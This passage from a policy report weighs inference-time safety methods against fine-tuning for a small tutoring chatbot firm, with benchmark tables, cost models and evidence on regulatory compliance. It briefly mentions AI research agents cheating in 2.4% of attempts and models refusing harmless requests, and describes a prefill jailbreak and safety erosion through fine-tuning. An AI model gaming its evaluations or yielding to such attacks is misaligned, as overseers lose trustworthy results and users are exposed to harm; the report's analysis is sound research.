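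These rates come from software that searches each reply for phrases such as "I cannot" or "sorry". A trained classifier that checked for harmful content instead rated 66.5% of the AdvBench replies safe before and 97.2% after, a gain of 31 points rather than 53. Chawla and colleagues prefer the phrase count because some of the unmodified models wrote gibberish, which the classifier counted as safe. Gibberish is useless to a customer but harmless, so the smaller gain is the better measure of safety.

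They compared several defences on the same requests using one general model, Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights. The figures show the percentage of requests refused, again measured by phrase count.

| Defence | HarmBench | AdvBench | Harmless but alarming (OR-Bench-Hard) | Harmless (JBB-Benign) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 | 17.5 | 11.0 | 10.0 |
| Fixed refusal opening | 82.0 | 97.7 | 23.7 | 29.0 |
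| Llama Guard on replies | 98.2 | 99.4 | 34.6 | 39.0 |
| ALIGNBEAM | 79.6 | 94.4 | 22.3 | 26.0 |

Llama Guard, an open guard model, blocked more harmful requests than ALIGNBEAM but also more harmless ones. The fixed opening, a cruder method than either, starts every reply with a refusal phrase and lets the model continue. A firm could hardly sell a product that did this, but the method scored close to ALIGNBEAM and slowed the model about half as much. Much of ALIGNBEAM's benefit on this model therefore seems to come from getting the first few words right.

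The claim that ALIGNBEAM keeps a model useful also warrants caution. Accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell only from 77.0% to 76.6%, but that test used one candidate instead of three, no judge, and a more permissive instruction to the safe model. The published figures therefore don't show that one setting can deliver both the refusals and the accuracy. All the safety prompts were single questions of 200 tokens or fewer, and the researchers didn't test attacks designed against the method itself.

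Blending can do much more damage when it continues through the reply. Gan, Li and Luo (*Beyond Token-Level Guidance*, 2026) used an earlier blending method to pair a mathematical model, Mathstral, with four different helper models. With three of them, its accuracy on school problems fell only from 79.0% to about 76%. With the fourth, Qwen3-8B, it fell to 27.7%. Most of the wrong replies contained the right answer, but the helper kept the model writing after it would have stopped, and the grading software took a later number as the answer. A pupil would see the correct answer followed by more working and a different answer. Nothing the researchers measured beforehand predicted which helper would cause this, so the tutoring firm would have to test its own pair of models on real homework.

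In *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025) made one of the fairest comparisons between blending and fine-tuning. They fine-tuned a model with 1.1 billion weights to recover when a reply starts badly, and used it to steer larger models. The small model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one run. If the two mostly agree, the request is probably harmless, and the software relies mainly on the large model. If they often disagree, the software gives the small model more weight and considers tokens that only the small model favours.

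They then gave two of the larger models the same kind of safety training directly and ran the same tests. In the attack shown here, the attacker writes the first 20 tokens of the reply, for instance "Sure, here is how", and the model continues from there.

| Model and defence | Attack success | School mathematics score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, none | 34.2% | 15.9% |
| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned | 4.5% | 11.6% |
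| Llama 2 7B, steered | 5.8% | 13.7% |
| Vicuna 7B, none | 68.8% | 24.6% |
| Vicuna 7B, fine-tuned | 26.7% | 11.0% |
| Vicuna 7B, steered | 10.3% | 22.4% |

Steering nearly matched fine-tuning on Llama 2 and clearly beat it on Vicuna, and it reduced mathematical performance less on both. On Llama 2, false refusals rose from 20.0% to 20.8% with steering and to 29.6% with fine-tuning. Replies came about 10% faster than with no defence because the large model only had to check proposals, so the inference-time method's advantage here did not come from using more computing on each reply.

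The result has limits. The models are old, and the method requires both models to use the same tokens. Someone also has to train the small model, although one developer could do that once for many firms. A pupil using an ordinary chat window cannot write the start of the chatbot's reply, and on three other kinds of attack, the steered Vicuna did slightly worse than the fine-tuned one.

A firm can also combine two sets of predictions from the same model. *SDA* calculates the token probabilities with and without a safety instruction, then amplifies the difference to strengthen the instruction's effect. Across eight open models, its replies won far more comparisons on helpfulness than they lost. For harmlessness, the margin of wins over losses averaged only 13 and 10 percentage points on two sets of harmful questions, and Vicuna 7B got worse on one of them. GPT-4.1 both decided how strongly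 to push each reply and judged the results, so the test is circular in the same way as Saglam and Kalogerias's.

### Steering the model's internal activity

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. Researchers can record these numbers for a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, then subtract the harmless average from the harmful average. The result is a direction in the model's internal activity associated with refusing. Activation steering adds a multiple of that direction to the numbers while the model writes, which makes refusal more likely.

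Gan and colleagues use a version of this called CREST to avoid the problem they found with blending. The model first writes a short sample (15 tokens for coding and mathematics). If its internal activity at that point resembles the activity behind unsafe replies, the software adds a safety direction taken from another model for only the next 50 tokens. Because CREST doesn't change the token probabilities directly, the model can still end its reply when it normally would.

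The gains were modest. The share of insecure code from a programming model fell from 18% to 14% on 351 tasks. A mathematics model's score on a test that mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones rose from 92% to 96%. A medical model's refusal rate for unsafe requests stayed at 99%. Accuracy on ordinary tasks hardly changed. Gan and colleagues did not test whether the method resists deliberate attacks.

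In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) object that activation steering tends to increase false refusals, slows models and needs careful tuning for each one. CREST's settings support the last point, since the maximum strength was 1.2 for coding and mathematics but 0.02 for medicine. A firm without a specialist on staff would struggle to find such values.

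Chhabra and colleagues' alternative, SPECTRA, changes some of the weights once, by direct calculation rather than training, so it isn't inference-time alignment. But they prove that, at the layer they edit, the change has the same effect as adding a refusal direction whose strength depends on the input. A rule that credited only weight changes, or only measures that leave the weights alone, would treat two nearly identical safeguards differently.

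### Whether trained-in safety lasts longer

Further fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, and many deployers will fine-tune a model for their own trade or download one that someone else has already specialised. This is a reason not to assume that safety training deserves more credit than methods added at inference time, even though it stays with the model wherever it is used.

Chawla and colleagues present ALIGNBEAM as a way to repair that damage, but their main results don't measure the damage. They report that three of the five models had never had safety training. For the medical and financial models, they give no refusal rates from before the specialist training. Low refusal rates in such models may mean that the models were never safe in the first place.

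They ran one true before-and-after test, fine-tuning a safety-trained Llama model on conversations about wealth management. The table shows the percentage of replies that each benchmark's classifier judged safe.

| Test | Before fine-tuning | After | After, with ALIGNBEAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 99.8 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| HarmBench | 95.2 | 95.2 | 98.2 |
| HarmBench, with background text | 98.4 | 90.3 | 100.0 |
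| Sorry-Bench | 83.6 | 75.7 | 85.0 |
| WildJailbreak | 62.2 | 81.4 | 62.9 |

After specialist training, safety fell on two tests, stayed about the same on two and rose sharply on WildJailbreak. ALIGNBEAM reversed both falls but also erased the improvement on WildJailbreak, and the combined system refused 53 of 100 harmless requests. These results are weak evidence that specialist training destroys safety, but they are a strong reason to test the result of adding any safeguard.

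Stronger evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have compared models directly with their specialised versions. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of Japanese medical conversations, found that medical fine-tuning lowered the safety scores of Qwen3-8B from 5.60 to 4.50 and Qwen3-32B from 6.40 to 4.85. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) compared Qwen3-8B with another medical version and found that the medical version did worse on every safety measure. For example, in 40 pairs of cases that differed only in the patient's demographic details, the medical version gave biased judgements in 13 pairs and the original in 6.

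Other studies are less consistent. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), the rate of unsafe replies rose by 59.6 percentage points in a model called UltraMedical and fell by 35.8 points in one called Aloe, whose training data included safety examples. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found the reverse for models with those names. The starting point may explain part of the difference, since the first study compared Aloe with a base model that already gave unsafe replies 59.7% of the time. The tests also covered different dangers. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) found no overall change in risk across three pairs of models, because the medical models mentioned fewer dangerous details, such as doses, while some of them became more overconfident.

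The damage may also be partly reversible. Chhabra and colleagues took the refusal direction from a safety-trained Llama 2 model and built it into the weights of a medical version. In a preliminary test, this lowered the success rate of one automated attack from 31% to 4%. Using the medical model's own refusal direction lowered it only to 25%. This suggests that fine-tuning had weakened the model's tendency to refuse without removing the internal structure behind it.

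Together, the studies show that later fine-tuning often, but not always, weakens safety training, and that the type of data matters. Trained-in safety therefore isn't reliably more lasting than safeguards added at inference time. It does carry over when someone copies the model into another product, whereas a separate guard may be left behind. Fine-tuning the model doesn't change a separate guard, but it is more likely to disrupt methods fitted to a particular model, since a steering direction or a value of λ may no longer suit the model afterward. If the tutoring firm fine-tunes its chatbot on past lessons, neither the original developer's safety results nor the firm's own earlier tests will still describe the product.

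## Working out what each method costs a small firm

For a small model, computing is cheap whether the firm uses an inference-time method or fine-tuning. One training run for the tutoring firm's chatbot would cost about $5. Most of the expense is staff time, training data and, for some firms, hosting. These figures matter because the case for crediting inference-time methods rests largely on cost, and usually assumes that they are cheap and fine-tuning is expensive.

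### Set-up work and running costs

A firm pays to set a method up, pays again whenever it has to redo that work, and pays a little more for every reply:

yearly cost = F × k + c × N

F is the cost of doing the set-up work once, and k is how many times a year the firm does it. N is the number of replies a year (2.4 million for the tutoring firm), and c is the added cost per reply.

Companies that host open models for many customers charge by the token, and their prices are a fair guide to what the computing is worth. Precision AI Academy's *Together AI*, a guide to one such host, lists $0.18 per million tokens for a Llama 3.1 model with eight billion weights. AI Tools Atlas lists $0.20 per million input tokens for small models at a rival host. A guard or reward model of similar size should cost about the same, so the figures below use $0.18 for the chatbot and $0.20 for its helper models.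 Suppose each reply involves 500 tokens of safety instructions, 700 of conversation and 300 of answer, and a helper model reads the conversation and the answer.

The cheapest kind of fine-tuning trains only a small add-on, called an adapter. Together AI's *Fine-Tuning Pricing* bases the charge on the number of tokens in the training data times the number of passes through them, plus the tokens used for checking. Wyse's *Together AI*, a price listing from April 2026, gives a starting rate of $0.48 per million tokens for small models. With 3,000 training examples of 1,000 tokens each, three passes and some checking, the firm would pay for 9.9 million tokens, or $4.75. Ten such runs would cost about $50. Precision AI Academy gives a much higher range, $3 to $20 per million tokens, but even at $20, ten runs would cost just under $2,000. More elaborate training can cost far more. OpenAI's *Billing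 guide for the reinforcement fine tuning API* lists $100 an hour for a method in which the model learns from graded attempts.

Someone also has to prepare the examples. Costbench's *Predibase vs Together AI Fine-tuning Pricing* puts that labour at $3,000 to $8,000, and the table uses the midpoint, $5,500. The remaining inputs are invented: staff time at $60 an hour, 20 hours to write and adjust the system prompt, which every option includes, and 40 more hours for any other method.

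| Option | Set-up, each time | Added cost per reply | Year's total, set up once | Year's total, set up twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | $1,200 | $0.00009 | $1,416 | $2,616 |
| Prompt and guard model | $3,600 | $0.00029 | $4,296 | $7,896 |
| Prompt and best-of-4 | $3,600 | $0.00170 | $7,680 | $11,280 |
| Prompt and adapter | $9,150 | $0.00009 | $9,366 | $18,516 |

The totals leave out testing and the chatbot itself, which the firm pays for anyway. Fine-tuning costs the most, but with one set-up a year it costs only about $5,000 more than the guard, and data preparation accounts for the difference.

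Best-of-4 also uses fewer drafts than LARA, whose results came from 20 drafts and two scoring models. At these prices, LARA's setup would add about $31,500 a year. A firm that runs four drafts but quotes LARA's results is overstating its protection.

Human review can cost more than any of these methods. In the starting case, the guard blocked 2,890 drafts a month, most of them harmless. If an employee spent two minutes reviewing each one, the work would take 1,156 hours a year and cost about $69,000. A rule that credited filters only when a person reviewed every blocked draft would make the guard the most expensive option in the table.

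### When fine-tuning becomes cheaper

An adapter costs more to set up than a guard or best-of-4 but less to run, so it becomes cheaper once a firm generates enough replies. The break-even volume is the extra set-up cost for the year divided by the saving per reply. Compared with best-of-4, an adapter set up once a year breaks even at $5,550 ÷ $0.00161, or about 3.4 million replies a year.

Small firms may have to repeat the work when they change the underlying model. The table shows the break-even volume for a firm that changes models twice a year, first if it redoes everything and then if it keeps whatever still works.

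| Adapter compared with | Set up once | Twice, everything redone | Twice, data and helper models kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 28 million | 56 million | 40 million |
| Best-of-4 | 3.4 million | 6.9 million | 5.0 million |

The last column is the most realistic. A guard reads text, so it can check any chatbot. The firm can reuse its training examples, but it has to train a new adapter because each adapter fits only one model. Fine-tuning never becomes cheaper than the system prompt alone, because it saves nothing per reply.

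These break-even volumes depend heavily on the price of the data. With one set-up a year, the break-even against best-of-4 would be 1.9 million replies if the data cost $3,000 and 5.0 million if it cost $8,000. The tutoring firm's 2.4 million falls between the two, so the firm would need a quote for the data to tell which method was cheaper. At any of these prices, its volume is far from the break-even against the guard.

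Hosting a tuned model can cost more than training it. A small firm that pays by the token would spend only about $650 a year on the chatbot at this volume, because it shares the hardware with other customers. A tuned model may need its own hardware. Together AI offers to run one on a dedicated server and charges by the minute until the customer switches it off. A year on an H100, a high-end AI chip, would cost about $35,000 at the $3.99 an hour that Wyse lists, or $56,400 at Costbench's figure of $4,700 a month. At the lower price, fine-tuning would be cheaper than best-of-4 only above about 21 million replies a year.

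The tutoring firm already rents a chip, so it avoids this cost. RCpedia's *Fine-Tuning Open Source Models* (2025), a Stanford guide, explains that a customer can train an adapter on Together AI's hardware, download it and run it elsewhere. But a firm that already rents a chip may get best-of-4 for almost nothing too. If the chip writes 1,000 tokens a second, a year's replies take about 200 hours, and four drafts of each take 800. The firm pays for all 8,760 hours anyway. Extra drafts would cost nothing until the evening homework rush used up the chip's capacity and the firm had to rent a second chip for another $35,000.

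So the premise is roughly right for firms that pay by the token, but only weakly right for the tutoring firm. A regulator judging whether a firm can afford fine-tuning should ask how the firm hosts its model before asking how many people it employs.

### Whether retraining is getting cheaper

Data and expert time make up most of the adapter's cost, and AI may soon reduce both. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to fix ten known faults, including deception, bias and compliance with disguised harmful requests, in small open models. Each agent, built on Claude Opus 4.8, read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and used the resulting score to plan its next attempt.

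The great majority of the methods retrained the model. Of 1,601 proposals, 56% relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, and 28% on preference optimisation, in which it learns to favour one answer over another. The results are therefore evidence that retraining is getting cheaper, but they don't show that inference-time methods work.

The training sets were small, with medians from about 300 examples for social bias to 2,800 for unsupported claims, and training on more examples generally didn't improve scores. Most methods used the target model's own answers, which a firm can regenerate with software when it changes models. The best method for each fault improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. Experienced researchers had submitted ideas for seven faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven,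 although the researchers had no chance to revise theirs.

An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid the researchers. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost $960, and half an hour of chip time for each of about 150 attempts would add roughly $300. If this search replaced the tutoring firm's $5,500 of data preparation, the yearly cost of its adapter would fall from $9,366 to about $5,100, less than best-of-4 and only $800 more than the guard. But Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports an earlier project that cost $22 per agent-hour, including training. At that rate, the search would cost about $5,300, and the firm would save almost nothing.

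A small firm couldn't simply copy the experiment, because Chen and colleagues had built the software that ran the agents and chosen several tests for each fault. They also had to watch for cheating, which they found in 2.4% of the attempts. Larger models needed far more computing. To fix ten faults at once in a model with 32 billion weights, Chen and colleagues gave each of twelve agents eight H100 chips for a week, which would cost about $64,000 in total at Wyse's price.

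Retraining also had side effects. Scores on a test of following instructions fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The automatic check for lost ability missed these drops because it had too few test questions to reliably detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. A chatbot that follows instructions less well may also follow its safety prompt less well, so the tutoring firm could pay for an adapter that weakens a protection it already had. In the 32-billion-weight run, 69 of the 73 rejected versions failed at least partly because they refused too many harmless requests.

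### What it costs to prove that a method works

A firm that wants credit must also show that its method works, and testing costs about the same whichever method it uses. Suppose a regulator asked the tutoring firm to have a person read 2,000 replies, at two minutes each, every time it changed its system. Each test would take 67 hours and cost $4,000, nearly three times the yearly cost of the system prompt. With one test included, a year of the guard would cost about $8,300 and a year of the adapter about $13,400. If the firm changed models twice a year, testing alone would cost $8,000.

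Testing doesn't change the break-even volumes, because every option needs it. But its cost limits how much a small firm can save when a rule accepts a cheaper method. The firm also can't rely on a single published test to keep that cost down. When Chen and colleagues had agents train a model against only one test of harmful requests, the model's score on that test rose, but its average score on three others barely moved.

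### Official estimates for the EU AI Act

Legal compliance can cost far more than either the method or the test. The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on providers of systems it classes as high-risk. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) estimated the cost of those duties in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which they wrote for the European Commission while officials were drafting the law. They assumed a product that had cost €170,000 to develop.

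| Item | Estimate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting the requirements | €29,277 per product | Training data, records, user information, human oversight, and accuracy and robustness |
| Certifying one product | €16,800–23,000 | Examination by an outside body |
| New quality management system | €193,000–330,000, then €71,400 a year | Written procedures, staff training, security, audits and one product's assessment |

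The last row describes a firm with 100 employees. For smaller firms, Renda and colleagues treated about half of the set-up and audit costs as fixed and scaled the rest by headcount. Under their formula, a twelve-person firm like the tutoring firm would pay about €179,000 to €256,000 in the first year, including €62,400 for an additional full-time employee to maintain the system. The estimates exclude fees for outside lawyers and consultants, on whom small firms are especially likely to depend.

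The $5,000 difference in cost between a guard and an adapter is small next to such a bill. If a rule accepted the guard but still required the full quality system, it would save the firm very little.

Most firms would never face the whole amount, however, and critics and defenders of the law disagreed over how many would. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, calculated that the law would cost European businesses €31 billion over five years, and warned that a small firm could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. CEPS, the research institute that had led the official study, replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the think tank had apparently applied the compliance cost to all AI spending. The official study had assumed that only 10% of systems would be high-risk and that firms already did some of the required work. CEPS suspected that the €400,000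 came from adding a year's maintenance to the highest set-up cost, which only a firm starting from nothing would pay. It also noted that in education the proposal covered only systems that assess students or decide who gets access to education. A chatbot that explains quadratic equations might therefore escape duties that might apply to one that marks exams.

Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, took a cost of about that size and calculated that it would cut an average small or medium-sized firm's profits by 40%. That firm had a turnover of €10 million, probably far more than a twelve-person tutoring company has. Commission staff rejected the whole approach. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), they had left quality systems out of their own assessment because most companies making AI already had one, so counting the cost would be "misleading".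 A maker of medical devices may already have one, but a tutoring firm is much less likely to. CEPS was right about the total for Europe, but the critics had a point about small firms that have no quality system yet.

The Commission's later figures are of little use for estimating such firms' costs. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied a proposal to simplify the law, repeated an earlier estimate of €100 million to €500 million a year for all high-risk providers, plus about €100 million for verification. It added that costs would be 34% higher without agreed technical standards. That percentage comes from a survey with 44 responses, almost half from companies with more than 750 employees. About 40% of those asked about costs gave no figure, and the average is 34% only if they are counted as expecting no increase. Among those who gave a figure,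 the average would be about 57%.

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposal projected savings of €297 million to €433 million a year. The largest fixed item, €223 million, came from dropping a duty to train staff about AI, which officials assumed cost each company €1,000. The proposal would also let about 7,000 more small and medium-sized firms use a simplified quality system, but the Commission did not estimate how much that would save, even though the quality system is the largest part of a small firm's compliance costs.

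The amended law took effect in July 2026 and delayed the high-risk duties for uses such as education until December 2027. ACT (2026), a trade group for small technology companies, welcomed the extra time but objected that a later deadline does not reduce the cost of complying.

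## Predicting how small firms respond to compliance costs

A small firm that faces an expensive safety duty can comply, file the right documents but change nothing, stay below any size limit that triggers the duty, withdraw the product, buy compliance from a large supplier, or ignore the rule. Researchers have seen firms do all of these under other laws. Much of the evidence comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the handling of personal data since May 2018. Almost none of it concerns AI safety, so any forecast for a credit rule depends on how closely firms' situation under that rule would match their situation under the laws already studied.

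### When credit changes a firm's decision

A firm that cares only about money complies when compliance costs less than the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Compared with a system prompt alone, and with one test a year included, a guard model costs the tutoring firm about $6,900 more a year and a fine-tuned adapter about $12,000 more. If the fine is $100,000 and the firm's chance of paying it in a given year is below 7%, the firm saves money by ignoring the rule, even if a guard would satisfy it. If the chance is above 12%, the firm would pay for the adapter if the law required one. Credit for the guard therefore changes whether this firm complies only when the chance is between 7% and 12%.

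Real firms also worry about lawsuits, customers and their own pupils, so some will comply even where the calculation predicts they won't. But the calculation suggests that cheap compliance can't replace enforcement, because a firm that nobody checks saves money by skipping even a cheap measure.

### Ignoring the rule

New York City's Local Law 144 is one of the few AI rules in force long enough for researchers to check compliance. Since July 2023, employers that use automated tools for hiring or promotion have had to get an independent bias audit every year, publish the report and post a notice with each job listing. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked for these documents at 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every public audit report under the law that they could find, and had only 44 by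 early November 2024.

These counts don't show how many employers broke the law, because an employer that uses no such tool doesn't need an audit, and outsiders usually can't tell which tools an employer uses. The city also had trouble detecting violations. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", partly because its compliance reviews were inaccurate. According to AI Audits USA, a website about such audits, the city flagged one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same group.

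A credit rule could have the same problem if each firm decides for itself whether the rule applies. If the tutoring firm filed nothing, the regulator couldn't tell whether it was exempt, unaware of the rule, or hoping to go unnoticed.

### Complying on paper only

Data on mobile apps give an unusually clear measure of how often developers declare compliance without complying. Apple and Google require developers to complete a standard label describing how each app uses personal data. *Existence, Antecedents and Consequences of Non-Compliance in Mobile App Markets* (Kesler, Skiera and colleagues, 2024) compared the labels with the behaviour of 852 apps in 19 countries. It used data from a company that buys advertising space and can see whether an app shares the phone's device ID, which lets advertisers track a user over time. About 40% of the apps shared the ID after declaring that they didn't.

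The motive was probably money, since advertisers pay more when they can identify the user. Kesler and colleagues estimated that the non-compliant apps earned 10% more advertising revenue on Apple's platform, and 70% more on Google's, than they would have earned without sending the ID. Older and larger apps complied more often, while popularity and user ratings made no difference. Compliance was only 4 percentage points higher when apps served European users, so even a strict law with large fines may have had little effect. The sample came from the apps with the most advertising traffic, and three-quarters were games, so it provides little evidence about obscure apps made by one or two people.

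The tutoring firm could similarly install a guard, keep the invoice, and then raise the blocking threshold until the guard blocked almost nothing. It would have a reason to, because pupils complain much more readily about refused homework questions than about a filter that is too lenient. A regulator that checked only whether the guard was installed would find nothing wrong.

### What firms of different sizes spend

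People often assume that regulation burdens the smallest firms most, because a fixed cost takes a larger share of a small budget. Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) tested this in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* by estimating the share of each firm's wage bill spent on compliance work. They rated 19,636 job tasks by how closely each relates to regulation and combined the ratings into a score for every occupation. They then applied the scores to a government survey of jobs and wages at about 1.2 million workplaces between 2002 and 2014.

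The average firm spent 1.34% of its wage bill on compliance by the narrowest definition and 3.33% by the broadest, which includes tax work. The share rose with firm size up to about 500 employees and fell beyond that. For firms of around 500 employees, it was about 47% higher than for the smallest firms and 18% higher than for the largest, so the largest firms' share was about 25% higher than the smallest firms'.

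Trebbi and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to exemptions, which shield small firms from many rules but expire as the firms grow. Large firms save money by giving compliance work to specialists, which helps explain the fall. The researchers also tested whether agencies enforce the rules less strictly against small firms, and found no evidence that this explained the pattern.

These results don't show that compliance would be cheap for a small firm. They measure what firms spend, and a firm that ignores a rule spends nothing on it. They exclude spending on outside lawyers and consultants, and they don't separate the one-time cost of learning the rules and setting up systems from other costs. Firms that never opened because of that one-time cost aren't in the data.

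The GDPR shows what can happen when a law covers firms of every size. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) compares EU firms with similar American firms in the same industry, before and after the law took effect. It uses a large cloud-computing company's records on tens of thousands of firms from 2015 to 2021. Two years after the law took effect, the EU firms stored about 26% less data than the American firms and used 15% less computing.

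Demirer and colleagues inferred the law's cost from these choices by estimating how much more expensive data would have had to become to make firms cut storage so much more than computing. The answer depends on how easily firms can substitute one for the other, and the researchers found that they can't do so easily. If data becomes 10% more expensive relative to computing, the ratio of computing to data rises by only about 3% to 4%. A noticeable shift in that ratio therefore implies a large rise in the cost of data, which they put at 22% on average, 29% for the smallest fifth of firms, and 14% for the largest fifth.

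Even so, data is a small part of most firms' costs. The researchers estimate that total running costs rose by about 0.6% for software firms and 0.1% for manufacturers. These figures exclude one-time set-up costs, which could matter more to a twelve-person company than the running costs do. The 22% is also an estimate from a model, and about 15% of the estimates for individual firms were negative, which the researchers attribute mostly to noise.

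Both studies fit the idea that small firms spend relatively little where the law exempts them and relatively more where it doesn't. But they measure different costs under different laws, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Staying below a size limit

Exemptions give a firm a reason not to grow. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) studied France, where many labour laws begin to apply at 50 employees, and found that some firms stay just below that number. Trebbi and colleagues cite it among several studies showing that Europe has unusually many firms below an efficient size and unusually few medium-sized ones.

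Suppose an AI rule exempts firms with up to 20 employees, and the full duty costs larger firms €60,000 a year, roughly the official EU estimate for one employee to maintain a quality system. A firm with 20 employees is then better off not hiring a 21st unless that person brings in at least €60,000 a year more than they cost, though a 22nd would add no further compliance cost. A firm with good prospects will hire anyway, while one that grows slowly may stay at 20 for years.

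Labour laws and AI rules differ because a factory usually needs more workers to produce more, while a chatbot company can multiply its users without hiring anyone. The tutoring firm could go from 200,000 replies a month to 20 million with much the same staff, perhaps using contractors for any extra work. A headcount limit might therefore do little to slow its growth while leaving a very widely used product exempt.

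### Dropping the product

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) makes the best-known case that privacy law drives products off the market. It tracks 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the rate of new releases fell by 47%. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell almost as sharply as the total, because developers can't easily predict which apps will succeed. Using a model of the app market, the paper estimates a long-run loss of 32% in the value consumers get from apps.

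The main objection is that Google was cleaning up its store at the same time. *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?* (2022) points out that Google announced in December 2017 that it would remove outdated apps, and that it tightened its review of copies and low-quality apps. The number of apps dropped by more than 116,000 in a single day in late March 2018, nearly two months before the law took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, shrank by about a tenth afterwards, much as it had before. Janßen and colleagues had considered Google's policy changes but judged that the timing didn't fit. Since the law applied equally to apps in Apple's store, the much smaller decline there is a good reason to doubt that the law caused most of the disappearances in Google's.

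Janßen and colleagues' October 2019 survey of 650 German app developers is a better guide. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. These are self-reports, and the survey missed developers who had left the business entirely. The responses still support the claim that some products disappear, but not the figure of a third.

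An old app with few users earns almost nothing, so a developer gives up little by removing it. The tutoring firm's chatbot may be its main source of income, in which case the firm would tolerate much higher costs before withdrawing it. Hobbyists and firms that offer a chatbot as a minor extra are more likely to quit.

### Buying compliance from a large supplier

Websites depend on outside suppliers for services such as advertising, visitor statistics and video hosting. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) recorded which suppliers more than 27,000 popular websites used. They visited each site repeatedly during 2018, using software that made the visits appear to come from France. One week after the GDPR took effect, the number of links between sites and suppliers had fallen by 15%. Three-quarters of the drop happened within two days of the deadline.

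Sites were more likely to keep their largest suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17%, which mostly benefited Google and Facebook. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a well-known supplier may offer a better product or seem less legally risky. By the end of 2018, both overall changes had disappeared. They persisted only in advertising, the category regulators had criticised most, where sites still used 6% fewer suppliers than before.

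Weak enforcement may partly explain the rebound. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until December 2020, and 21 of the 30 national authorities said they lacked the staff, money or technical resources they needed. The industry was also growing anyway, which makes the long-run effect hard to isolate. Meanwhile, use of suppliers that sell privacy tools, such as consent pop-ups, more than doubled. Johnson and colleagues cite other research that found sites loading tracking cookies before visitors had agreed to anything, so some of the compliance that firms bought was also only nominal.

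In New York, three companies produced more than half of the published hiring audits, according to AI Audits USA. A credit rule for AI would probably also give a few suppliers most of the business. The tutoring firm can't judge guard models very well, so it would choose the one most other firms use, which is the easiest to defend to an inspector. This could improve safety if the popular guard is good, since a large supplier can afford testing that a firm of twelve people cannot. But it could also make it harder for a small company with a better guard to find buyers.

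### How a weak rule can lower total safety

A rule aimed at deployers may also change what model builders do. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study this possibility with a mathematical game between two firms. A model maker moves first and brings a product up to safety level a. A specialist then adapts it for a particular market and raises it to a final level b. In the simplest version, the profits are

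maker's profit = s × b − a²

specialist's profit = (1 − s) × b − (b − a)²

where s is the maker's share of the revenue. Customers pay more for a safer product, so revenue equals b. The squared terms are the costs of safety work, which rise faster the more of it a firm does.

With no rule, the specialist adds safety until a little more would cost as much as it brings in, which happens when b − a = (1 − s)/2. The maker likewise chooses a = s/2. If they split the revenue equally, each contributes 0.25, and the product's safety level is 0.50.

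Suppose a regulator requires only the specialist to deliver a safety level of at least 0.49. The maker can stop spending on safety, because the law obliges the specialist to make up the difference. Meeting the requirement alone costs the specialist 0.240, slightly less than its 0.245 share of the revenue, so it stays in business. The table applies the formulas to several rules, with revenue split equally in each case.

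| Rule | Maker's contribution | Specialist's contribution | Final safety | Maker's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Specialist must reach 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
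| Maker must reach 0.50, specialist 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

In this example, a requirement between 0.375 and 0.50 makes the product less safe than no rule. The maker earns more by continuing to invest if the requirement is below that range. A requirement above the range can't reduce safety, although at 0.60 it leaves the specialist no profit. Laufer and colleagues prove that every game of this form has a harmful requirement just below the unregulated level, as long as both firms get some of the revenue. The harmful range is wider when the maker takes a larger share.

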